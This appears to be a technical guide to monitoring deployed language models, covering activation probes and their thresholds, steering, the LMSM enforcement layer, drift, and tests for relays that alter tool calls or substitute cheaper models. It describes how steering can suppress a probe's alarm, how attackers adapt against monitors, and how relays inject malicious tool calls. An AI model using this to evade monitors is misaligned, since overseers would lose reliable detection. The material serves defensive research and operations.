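| interp-engine | 34 standard points | More than 50 models checked | About 7 times as fast as Transformers in one test, according to its developer |

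These speeds aren't directly comparable, because the developers used different models, hardware and tasks. A tool also looks faster when compared with Transformers than with vLLM, because Transformers is much slower. An operator who already runs vLLM mainly needs to know how much the tool would slow it down.

The 42% figure comes from ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, where DMI-Lib's slowdown on the same task was 2.7%. The gap was much smaller for single requests (20.4% against 14.0%). DMI-Lib is a research preview whose interfaces may change, according to its repository, *DMI*. vLLM-Lens is probably the simplest choice for a probe on one layer of a very large model. DMI-Lib and interp-engine are better suited to research that needs activations from many points inside each layer.

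### How much data a capture produces

The volume of data is easy to calculate:

bytes per second = numbers per vector × bytes per number × layers × tokens per second

If a model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, stored at 2 bytes per number, one vector takes 8,192 bytes. Saving one vector from every layer takes about 262 kB per token, so a server that processes 10,000 tokens per second would produce 2.6 GB of activations every second. A 2 GB ring buffer would fill in less than a second if nothing emptied it.

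Most uses need only part of this. The table assumes 500 tokens in total per request, so the server handles 20 requests per second.

| What the operator stores | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 2.6 GB | 226 TB |
| One layer, every token | 82 MB | 7.1 TB |
| One layer, last prompt token only | 164 kB | 14 GB |
| One 4-byte probe score per token | 40 kB | 3.5 GB |

Goodfire captured activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over 3 billion tokens. It wanted them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many. Even for one layer, the activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kB per token. A machine with eight GPUs captured activations for 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could finish in six hours.

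Storing only scores takes little space, but nobody can later run a different probe on activations that the operator discarded. Storing full activations makes this possible, but they need the same protection as the text log. For example, vLLM's built-in extraction saves the token IDs in the same file, and anyone with the model's tokenizer can turn those back into text. vLLM also has a setting that lets applications choose where the server saves the file, which the vLLM project recommends only for trusted applications because it lets them write files anywhere on the server.

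### Recomputing activations afterwards

An operator can store only the tokens and recompute the activations when somebody needs them. A second copy of the model processes the logged prompt and response together, and the tool captures the activations at every position. This is much faster than generating the response again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. It doesn't slow the live service, and an investigator can wait until after an incident to choose which layer to capture. Goodfire captured its data this way from existing text, so it could do without CUDA graphs, which matter mainly during generation.

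The log must include the exact token IDs, including special tokens and any tokens the operator forced. Text alone may not be enough, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways and the engine may have removed a stop string. The second copy must also have the same weights and any steering the operator used. The method doesn't work for closed models. A customer could have an open-weight model read a transcript from Claude, but this would capture the open-weight model's activations, not Claude's.

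*Quote*, the engine for forcing tokens, can't output activations itself, so it recomputes them. After each response, it runs the final tokens through a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B in Hugging Face's software and examines layer 16. Its developer admits that the values may not match those from the original run.

One reason is rounding. The 16-bit format bf16 has only about two to three significant digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. The order of operations therefore affects the result, and several things can change the order or the precision:

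- Different software. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that vLLM computes queries, keys and values in one combined operation, while Hugging Face's software may compute them separately. The two may also use different attention methods and round at different points. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) likewise warns that loading the same weights into two engines doesn't guarantee the same computation.
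- Different batches. Other users' requests can affect rounding. *Language Model Security Modules* ran each prompt twice in shared batches, and its probes led to different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. In a slower vLLM mode that removes the effect of batching, all 5,964 pairs matched.
- Reading instead of generating. *Vosti* (2026) found that one attention method in SGLang, another serving engine, uses different calculations for reading a prompt and for generating tokens. Recomputing a response in one pass could therefore give slightly different values even on the original server.

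The 0.8% to 6.3% range probably overstates the problem for recomputation. In those tests, a tiny difference could change one generated token and, as a result, the rest of the response. Recomputation uses the logged tokens, so the text can't diverge. Small differences would matter mainly when a probe's score is close to its threshold.

Other mismatches are much larger. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, a 16-bit format with a smaller range than bf16. The model's activations exceeded that range, and the three deepest of the four captured layers contained no usable numbers. Mistakes in matching up two programs' outputs can also look like differences in the model. *Ekka* (2026), a tool for finding errors in serving engines, has to join Hugging Face's separate queries, keys and values before it can compare them with vLLM's combined output.

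Recomputing activations is safest with the same engine, version and precision as the live service. With vLLM's built-in extraction, an operator can send the logged tokens as a prompt and request one new token. The operator should also capture activations live for a small sample of requests, recompute them, and compare both the vectors and the probe scores. If the scores differ by 0.01 on average, a recomputed score of 0.95 against a threshold of 0.5 is probably reliable, but with a recomputed score of 0.505, the original could have been on either side of the threshold.

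## Acting on activations while the model writes

To act on an activation, a monitoring tool has to turn thousands of numbers into a score, combine the scores of many tokens, and compare the result with a threshold. It then has to respond, for example by refusing the request, before any harmful text reaches the user.

### From a vector to a score

The simplest probe is linear:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b to get s. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5, then s = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts s to a probability of 75%.

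To find w and b, a developer runs labeled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The model itself doesn't change. Kramár and colleagues use activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe at Anthropic that joins the activations from every layer of Claude into one long vector. In their tests, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through.

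Even running a probe on every layer takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe produces a score for every token, but the operator usually needs one decision about a prompt or response. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the threshold is 0, and a harmful passage of ten tokens scores 4 per token while everything else scores −2. The average is −1.94, so averaging the scores would miss the passage. Taking the highest score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which a single token scored 4. Averaging over every window of ten tokens and taking the highest average separates the two cases,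 because the harmful passage scores 4 and a window containing the stray token scores −1.4.

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern on very long prompts, many close to a million tokens. They trained all the probes below on short prompts. The probes differ in more than their pooling method, so pooling may not explain the whole gap.

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
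|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (three versions) | 0.0–0.4% | 7.8–82.1% |
| Highest ten-token window, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate of a probe with learned weights from 87.9% to 1.3%, but was 22 times as expensive. The team chose the ten-token window for further experiments.

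The moving average in the table follows this rule:

eₜ = β sₜ + (1 − β) eₜ₋₁

With β at 0.5, the value the team used, one token scoring 4 among tokens scoring −2 raises the average to 1, which is enough for a false alarm. The advantage of a moving average is that the server stores only one number per request. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over 16 tokens and switch to a moving average when they run it.

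### Choosing a threshold

The developer chooses the threshold on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. A threshold chosen on the training examples would look more accurate than it is. The developer also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of errors, in which a false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate on attacks:

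loss = (50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Suppose one threshold flags 1% of ordinary requests and misses 5% of attacks, for a loss of 1.36%. A higher threshold flags 0.3% and misses 10%, for a loss of 1.18%. The formula favors the higher threshold even though it misses twice as many attacks, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

A company more worried about misses can choose to block more harmless requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A published error rate therefore reflects the company's priorities as well as the quality of its detector.

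### What an alarm can trigger

When a score exceeds the threshold, the server might only add a flag to the log, or it might refuse the request, stop the response, run a slower classifier, or switch to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes switching models. When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. These classifiers are small AI systems and may not be probes, but a probe could trigger the same switch.

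The server can also respond by steering, which changes the activation itself:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction associated with some behavior, and α sets the strength. Developers often find v by averaging the activations on each of two sets of text, such as refusals and helpful answers, and subtracting the second average from the first. Adding v should then make refusals more likely, and subtracting it should make them less likely.

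Steering usually has side effects, because v also changes other things the model represents. If a probe with weights u measures an unrelated property, steering at the same layer changes its score by α(u · v), which is zero only if u and v are at right angles. A sparse autoencoder for the small model Gemma-3-4B has 262,144 features, but a space with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand directions all at right angles to each other. A vector meant to encourage refusals could therefore change the model's tone or how well it writes code. If α is too large, the activation can be far from anything the model encountered in training, and the text may become repetitive or incoherent.

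The same formula shows how steering can interfere with monitoring. Suppose a request scores 1.5 on a probe for harmful intent, α is 3, and u · v is −0.8. After steering, the score is 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so the probe no longer triggers an alarm even though the request hasn't changed. *Language Model Security Modules* suggests that each rule declare which activations it reads, such as those from before steering.

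An operator should therefore test several values of α and measure both the intended effect and performance on unrelated tasks. Speed is less of an obstacle, since Blum and colleagues' system can change activations with little slowdown. Steering only when a probe raises an alarm exposes fewer responses to side effects.

Steering is also hard to detect from outside because a steered answer would look like any other answer. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic described safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The safeguards would make the model less effective through methods such as steering vectors, prompt changes or light retraining, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that the company predicted minimal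 impact on the model's other behavior. Researchers objected, and Anthropic revised the card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. A proxy can log a change of model if it is reported, just as it can log a refusal.

### Applying a score to the right request

Even an accurate probe offers no protection if the server applies its score to the wrong user, skips the check, or sends the text before the check finishes. *Language Model Security Modules* describes a system, LMSM, that handles these problems once for any detector. The idea comes from Linux, where security modules supply the rules and the operating system makes sure that it consults them. LMSM has three duties:

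1. Keep evidence with its request. LMSM stores scores under the request's identifier and not under its row in the batch, which can change at every step. It creates an empty record when a request enters the batch and deletes the record when the request finishes.
2. Carry out the declared checks. The operator's policy lists the activations to read and when to evaluate them. LMSM refuses to start if the engine can't provide them. While the server runs, each captured activation carries a step number, so LMSM can tell if a capture didn't happen. It records whether the checks on each request were completed, failed, or never came due because the answer was too short.
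3. Release text only after the checks. A gate holds the response until then. If a check failed, the user receives a fixed refusal. If the answer ended before the check, the policy determines whether to release it.

The researchers tested the second and third duties by deliberately removing captured data from 416 requests. LMSM refused all of them.

They also tested the system without the first duty. They left the probes and thresholds unchanged but stored the scores by batch row and didn't clear them between requests. This changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the server released 878 responses that the same policy would otherwise have refused. It happened without an attacker, because scores became attached to other people's requests as rows moved and new requests replaced old ones. An operator who tested only the probe's accuracy would not have found this fault.

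### How well LMSM's probes worked

The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 15 probes for different kinds of harm. The "checkpoint" policy evaluated each response once, after 64 tokens, using activations from the prompt and those tokens. The "anytime" policy evaluated the response after every token. Two guard models were used to assess the results. Llama Guard 3 classified whether the released responses were harmful, and WildGuard identified refusals.

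| Test | No enforcement | Checkpoint | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses on HarmBench | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful responses on StrongREJECT | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Harmful responses on WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

On the 602 HarmBench prompts in this test, the checkpoint policy reduced harmful responses from about 237 to 20. On XSTest, which consists of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, false refusals rose from 2 to about 8. A policy of the same structure kept at least 98.6% of normal throughput on larger Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 96.4% on Qwen3-4B.

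The improvement held with another judge and on unfamiliar prompts. HarmBench's classifier was stricter than Llama Guard, but the rate it measured also fell, from 50.1% to 8.4%. On prompts about behaviors the researchers hadn't used during development, the rate fell from 36.2% to 2.2%.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a live service than the XSTest figure suggests. The checkpoint policy interfered with 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests, and at that rate it would interfere with 22,000 of every million.

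LMSM can also use features from released sparse autoencoders and from transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate part of a layer. A transcoder policy for Qwen3-4B needed only 15 of 163,840 features. Its cybercrime rule reduced the rate of harmful responses to cybercrime prompts from 46.5% to 1.0%. An autoencoder rule for chemical and biological harm on Gemma-3-4B reduced the rate only from 46.3% to 25.9%. An operator can turn each rule on or off, but should test it first.

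These tests leave several gaps:

- They cover only single-turn requests. An attacker could spread a request over a long conversation or hide instructions in a document that the model retrieves.
- Nobody tried to evade these particular probes. The researchers cite earlier work in which attackers who targeted a specific activation monitor got past it.
- The checkpoint policy never examines anything after token 64. The tests ran with reasoning on, so those tokens would usually be the start of the model's reasoning and not its answer.
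- The gate holds the whole response. At 80 tokens per second, a response at the tests' limit of 16,384 tokens would take more than three minutes to appear. The design allows streaming, but the version in the tests doesn't do it.
- LMSM doesn't support models split across several GPUs, which rules out many large models.

### Locating risk within a response

LMSM's tested policies make one decision about each response, but an operator who wants to stop a response partway through or mark the risky part needs to know where the problem begins. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team describes a probe that produces ten scores at every token. Eight classify the user's request, one estimates whether the response so far is unsafe, and one whether it contains made-up or incorrect claims. The probe runs inside vLLM or SGLang and adds less than 0.5% overhead to serving the model.

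Training such a probe is difficult because most datasets label only complete responses. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one of them later becomes harmful. If every token received the label of its whole response, the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the errors on high-scoring tokens during training:

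weightₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sₜ is the score averaged over nearby tokens, and τ controls how much more weight high-scoring tokens get. With τ at 1, a token that scores 2 gets 148 times as much weight as one that scores −3. The probe therefore learns mainly from the harmful part of a harmful response. In a harmless response, the tokens with the highest scores are the likely false alarms, so training corrects those most strongly.

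The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that scores are mostly noise early in training, so this approach can put a lot of weight on tokens that scored high by accident. SingProbe starts with nearly equal weights and gives more weight to high-scoring tokens only as the scores begin to differ. The Sing Team also built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, that tests whether a guard raises no alarm during a harmless opening and reacts promptly when harmful text begins.

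SingProbe and LMSM solve different problems, but SingProbe's scores could serve as evidence in LMSM, which accepts any detector that turns a request's own activations into named numbers. Scoring every token doesn't by itself guarantee that the server will hold back the right user's text in time.

### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google have published the most detailed accounts of probes for commercial models. Both use a language model as a second check on some of the exchanges they probe. Anthropic's second classifier examines every exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold, while Kramár and colleagues at Google consult a language model only when the score falls between two thresholds.

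Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. This was a "shadow" deployment, in which a system makes decisions about real requests without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combined both results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

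Out of a million requests, the system would have sent about 55,000 for a second check and refused 500 (0.05%). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, while the technical paper defines it as the share of all requests refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the true false alarm rate could be lower. The first system's figure was 0.38%. However, a later Anthropic system with two language-model classifiers and no probe refused only 0.036%, so the probe mainly lowered cost and improved resistance to attacks. The new system cost about one-eighth as much to run as the two-classifier system.

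The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than the scores of two language-model classifiers, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Claude Opus 5 uses the same arrangement for cybersecurity requests.

Google's figures come from test sets, not live Gemini traffic. The team compared its selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts.

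| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI to avoid detection missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. A combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone had a slightly lower overall error, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true order could be the reverse.

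The companies seem to differ on how well probes resist determined attackers. Anthropic argues that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in what each team tested. In Anthropic's test, people spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the combined system and found one serious vulnerability, but no attack that worked on all eight target questions. This is good evidence that a probe backed by a strong classifier resists attacks, but it doesn't show that the probe would do so alone.

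### How probes go stale

A probe's weights work only with the model whose activations they were trained on. Retraining that model can change which direction in its activations corresponds to harmful intent. The probe fails with an error if the new activations have a different length, but otherwise it keeps producing scores that look normal and may no longer measure harmful intent. The Sing Team trained separate versions of SingProbe for 29 models, and an operator who fine-tunes one of those models should retest its probe.

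Even a small shift in the average score can matter. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves centered on −3 and 1.28 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The table shows what happens if a model update moves all the scores by the same amount.

| Change in scores | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
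| None | 90% | 0.13% |
| Up by 1 | 98.9% | 2.3% |
| Down by 1 | 61% | 0.003% |

A downward shift is more dangerous than an upward one, which is easy to notice because users complain about refusals. After a downward shift, alarms become rarer, and the operator might conclude that the probe has improved or that attacks have stopped.

A probe can also become less accurate when users start doing something new, even if the model stays the same. Google's probes with learned weights missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.9% of long ones. A service that began with short questions and later let users upload whole code repositories could have the same problem. A new language, tool or system prompt could also produce activations unlike those in the probe's training data. Attackers change their methods too, keeping the ones that work.

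Operators can detect much of this with routine checks. They can keep a fixed set of labeled examples and run it through the model and probe after every update, before the new version handles real requests. This will reveal changes in the model but not in the traffic. To detect changes in traffic, they can track the distribution of scores, separately for long prompts, new features and each language, and label some recent requests. Each log entry should include the versions of the model, probe and threshold, because a score of 1.5 may not mean the same thing in June as it did in March.

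Missed attacks are the hardest errors to find. In the earlier example of a million requests, the guard missed 10 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would almost certainly contain none of them. It is more efficient to send requests that score just below the threshold to a slower classifier. This misses attacks that score very low, so the operator also needs user reports, investigations of known incidents, and regular attempts by testers to get past the probe.

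When the checks reveal a problem, the operator may only need to move the threshold if all the scores have shifted by a similar amount. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests now overlap, no threshold will separate them, and the operator has to retrain the probe on new examples. The operator can first run the new probe in shadow mode, as Anthropic did, to see how many requests it would flag before letting it refuse any.

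## Checking that the proxy and the model are the ones claimed

The logs and checks described so far assume that the proxy passed messages on faithfully and that the model named in the log wrote the answers. A company that runs its own proxy and buys directly from the provider can usually rely on both. Many developers instead use a relay, a proxy through which a third party resells access to models, often below the official price. The relay controls the model name, the token counts and the bill that the customer sees, so none of these is independent evidence. (Whether an authentic record of a model's reasoning explains its answer is a separate question.)

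### What a decrypting proxy can read and change

A proxy decrypts the traffic it forwards, so its operator can read every prompt, response, tool call and tool result, including any passwords or keys they contain. A dishonest operator could copy secrets or change messages, as Xie, Wu and colleagues explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026).

Changing a tool call is more dangerous than changing an answer, because an agent may execute the call before anybody reads it. Suppose a model generates a call for a coding agent to run a harmless command, and the relay changes one argument. The altered call is still valid and the agent never receives the original, so it runs the altered command with the developer's permissions. That command could read private files or install software. The agent's log would then record the harmful command as the model's output, and an investigator could wrongly blame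 the model.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which responses were altered on their way to four popular coding agents. None of the agents resisted without extra safeguards. The paper also cites *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 428 relays in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials. A relay can also work normally until a particular tool or keyword appears, so a short test may find nothing.

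### The LiteLLM compromise

Even an honest operator's proxy can harm its users if somebody tampers with its software. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, server login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to the attackers. A gateway's environment variables often include its access keys for model providers. The published accounts don't mention stolen prompts, but a database password could have given the attackers access to a gateway's stored log.

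FutureSearch, which first reported the malicious release to PyPI, describes the discovery in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A code editor plug-in had installed LiteLLM automatically, and a bug in the malicious code crashed the machine. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the packages and says they were quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes. Neither explains the difference. The download count isn't the number of victims, since automated systems may download a package many times.

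Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack in *Security Townhall Updates* to a security scanner that the company's build system installed without specifying an exact version. They explain that a compromised release of the scanner could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Either of two measures that PyPI recommends would have protected most gateways in this attack: a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, or a waiting period of, for example, three days before installing anything new.

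LiteLLM now signs its Docker images so that customers can check where they came from. A signature doesn't help if attackers steal the signing key too.

### What 20 relays delivered

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service, then repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

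| Finding | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Relays whose answers differed from the official model's | 9 of 20 | 8 of 19 |
| Relays that returned tool calls although the request forbade them | 4 | 0 |
| Confirmed malicious additions to code and setup answers | 0 of 1,686 | 0 of 1,646 |
| Relays that reported at least 4,200 extra input tokens | Not compared | 5 |

In the first round, the answers differed at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about 7% of the time, and the researchers neither chose the relays at random nor fixed the sample size in advance. The study is therefore weak evidence that price matters, but much stronger evidence that some relays give worse answers. At one relay, "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of the questions right, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

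Even that gap doesn't prove that another model answered. A relay might add its own instructions, change the reasoning settings or return stored answers. In an early pilot, removing one instruction about when to refuse coincided with a rise in Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40.

The results also changed over time. Seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model moved into or out of the group with different answers. One relay's GPT-6 Astra matched the official service in the first round and scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. When asked the same question, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Wu and colleagues consider this consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to a model with older knowledge, but they couldn't confirm it.

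The forbidden tool calls were for a dummy tool, and the researchers executed none of them. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls. The cause could have been the relay, the company behind it or an error in translating between formats. Whatever the cause, rejecting any call that the application's request didn't allow protects the application.

The researchers found no malicious additions, which is reassuring only for ordinary use. They sent single, harmless requests with no real credentials, so they would not have detected a relay that attacks only long agent sessions.

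Billing was hard to check. OpenAI counted 36 input tokens for one question, but two relays reported 4,416. The relays might have added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count. Six relays let customers query their account balance, and the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent at all six. One of the six was also among the five relays that reported thousands of extra tokens, so a customer who only compared its charges with its reported tokens would have found nothing wrong.

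### Testing which model answered

The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but a relay can add a system prompt that tells the model to give a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several tests that don't rely on the model's description of itself. Many of their experiments used quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory.

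One test compares the distribution of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates:

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the suspect service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. E is the average over many pairs. Suppose each answer is either "heads" or "tails", and the trusted copy returns "heads" 70% of the time and the suspect service 50%. The average of k is 0.58 for two trusted answers, 0.50 for two suspect answers, and 0.50 for one of each, so D = 0.08. If the two distributions were identical, D would be 0.

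Real samples give a D slightly different from 0 even when the models are the same. To allow for this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

Log probabilities can reveal a small change in the model even when its output text is the same. However, many services don't return them, and different hardware or software can also change them slightly.

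| Test | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each model's writing | Did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals |
| Comparing distributions of answers | Did no better than chance when a quantized model wrote 20% of the answers |
| Benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a large multiple-choice exam, and its quantized version 77.8% |
| Exact match at temperature 0 | Outputs from commercial services and the researchers' own copies never matched fully, even for the same model |
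| Log probabilities | The service has to return them, and the tester needs a trusted copy |

A dishonest service can also defeat a test by recognizing it. If the service sends well-known benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, its test results will match the real model's. Testers should therefore write new questions and send them from the account they use for ordinary traffic.

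### Catching partial substitution

A relay could also replace the model on only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a test called IRIS to detect this. It uses prompts that request short random strings, such as a list of digits, because models produce some digits and patterns more often than others. IRIS collects answers from the genuine model and likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on them. It then counts "tells", answers that would be unusual for the genuine model.

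If the relay replaces a share ε of the answers, the expected share of tells is:

f = (1 − ε)a + εq

If a tell appears in a fraction a of the genuine model's answers and a fraction q of the substitute's, a relay that substitutes a fraction ε of its answers will return tells in a fraction f = (1 − ε)a + εq of them. Rearranging gives ε = (f − a) / (q − a). For example, if a is 2%, q is 62% and f is 8%, the relay is replacing about 10% of the answers.

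The tester can also work out how many queries to send. If the genuine model almost never produces a tell, the number needed for a probability δ of missing the substitution is:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With q at 60% and δ at 5%, detecting a substitution takes 50 queries if it affects 10% of responses and 100 if it affects 5%. If the two models produce similar strings, halving that share can quadruple the number of queries needed instead of doubling it.

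In one analysis of commercial models, IRIS needed roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to detect substitution rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. A stricter version with a fixed false alarm rate used 80 queries. It caught 85% of cases in which another model wrote 30% of the answers, and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. The 85% excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because IRIS had trouble telling them apart. Many of these pairs are closely related models, and they matter because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious substitute.

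Wu and colleagues' factual questions had the same weakness. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with another model's, their test always detected the substitution when the other model was Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of the time when it was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model related to Astra.

IRIS sets the number of queries in advance but not when to send them. Sending them all at once could miss a relay that substitutes only during busy hours. Suppose a relay uses a cheaper model for two hours a day. Queries sent at random times over several days would reach that model 8.3% of the time, and by the formula above, 60 queries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one tell. The tester should choose the number of queries and the threshold beforehand, because checking after every query and stopping at the first suspicious result would cause more false alarms.

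These tests can raise an alarm when there is no fraud. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in software. A dishonest provider could also pass the tests by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one on them.

### Sealing the proxy in hardware

AEGIS, by Xie and colleagues, is a relay whose operator can't read or change the messages. The part that handles them runs in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even its administrator can't look into. The enclave decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the response unchanged. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account are handled outside the enclave.

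Before sending a request, a small program on the customer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed statement of what code it is running. The program checks that:

1. the signature traces back to the hardware platform's vendor and the enclave isn't in debugging mode;
2. the hash of the enclave's code matches the one the customer approved;
3. the statement includes a random number that the program has just sent, which rules out an old copy;
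4. the statement matches the encryption certificate of the current connection.

If any check fails, the program sends nothing. Before approving a hash, the customer reviews the source code, builds it, and confirms that the build's hash matches one the operator has published in a public log. Reviewing the code is feasible because the core of the relay has only 851 lines.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2 milliseconds from the enclave. A 4 MB request takes an extra 183 milliseconds. In tests, AEGIS blocked attempts to alter tool calls and steal secrets, all of which succeeded against an ordinary relay.

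The attestation identifies the code but can't show that it is harmless, so the customer has to review it. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and researchers have previously reconstructed text from such information. AEGIS also assumes that the hardware is secure and the provider is honest, so it can't show which model the provider ran.

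AEGIS is also a poor monitoring proxy by design, because it neither logs message content nor filters tool calls. An operator could add these functions inside the enclave, but customers would then have more code to review. Customers could instead run their own logger and filter before the request reaches the relay.

A provider could use similar hardware to prove which model answered. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B this way, it lost 15% of its speed with one request at a time, but only 3% with 64 at a time. The slowdown seems acceptable, but providers would have to adopt the hardware and publish hashes of their software and weights. For a closed model, a matching hash would show that the provider ran the weights it had committed to, without revealing them.

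### Protecting the log

An operator can make later changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

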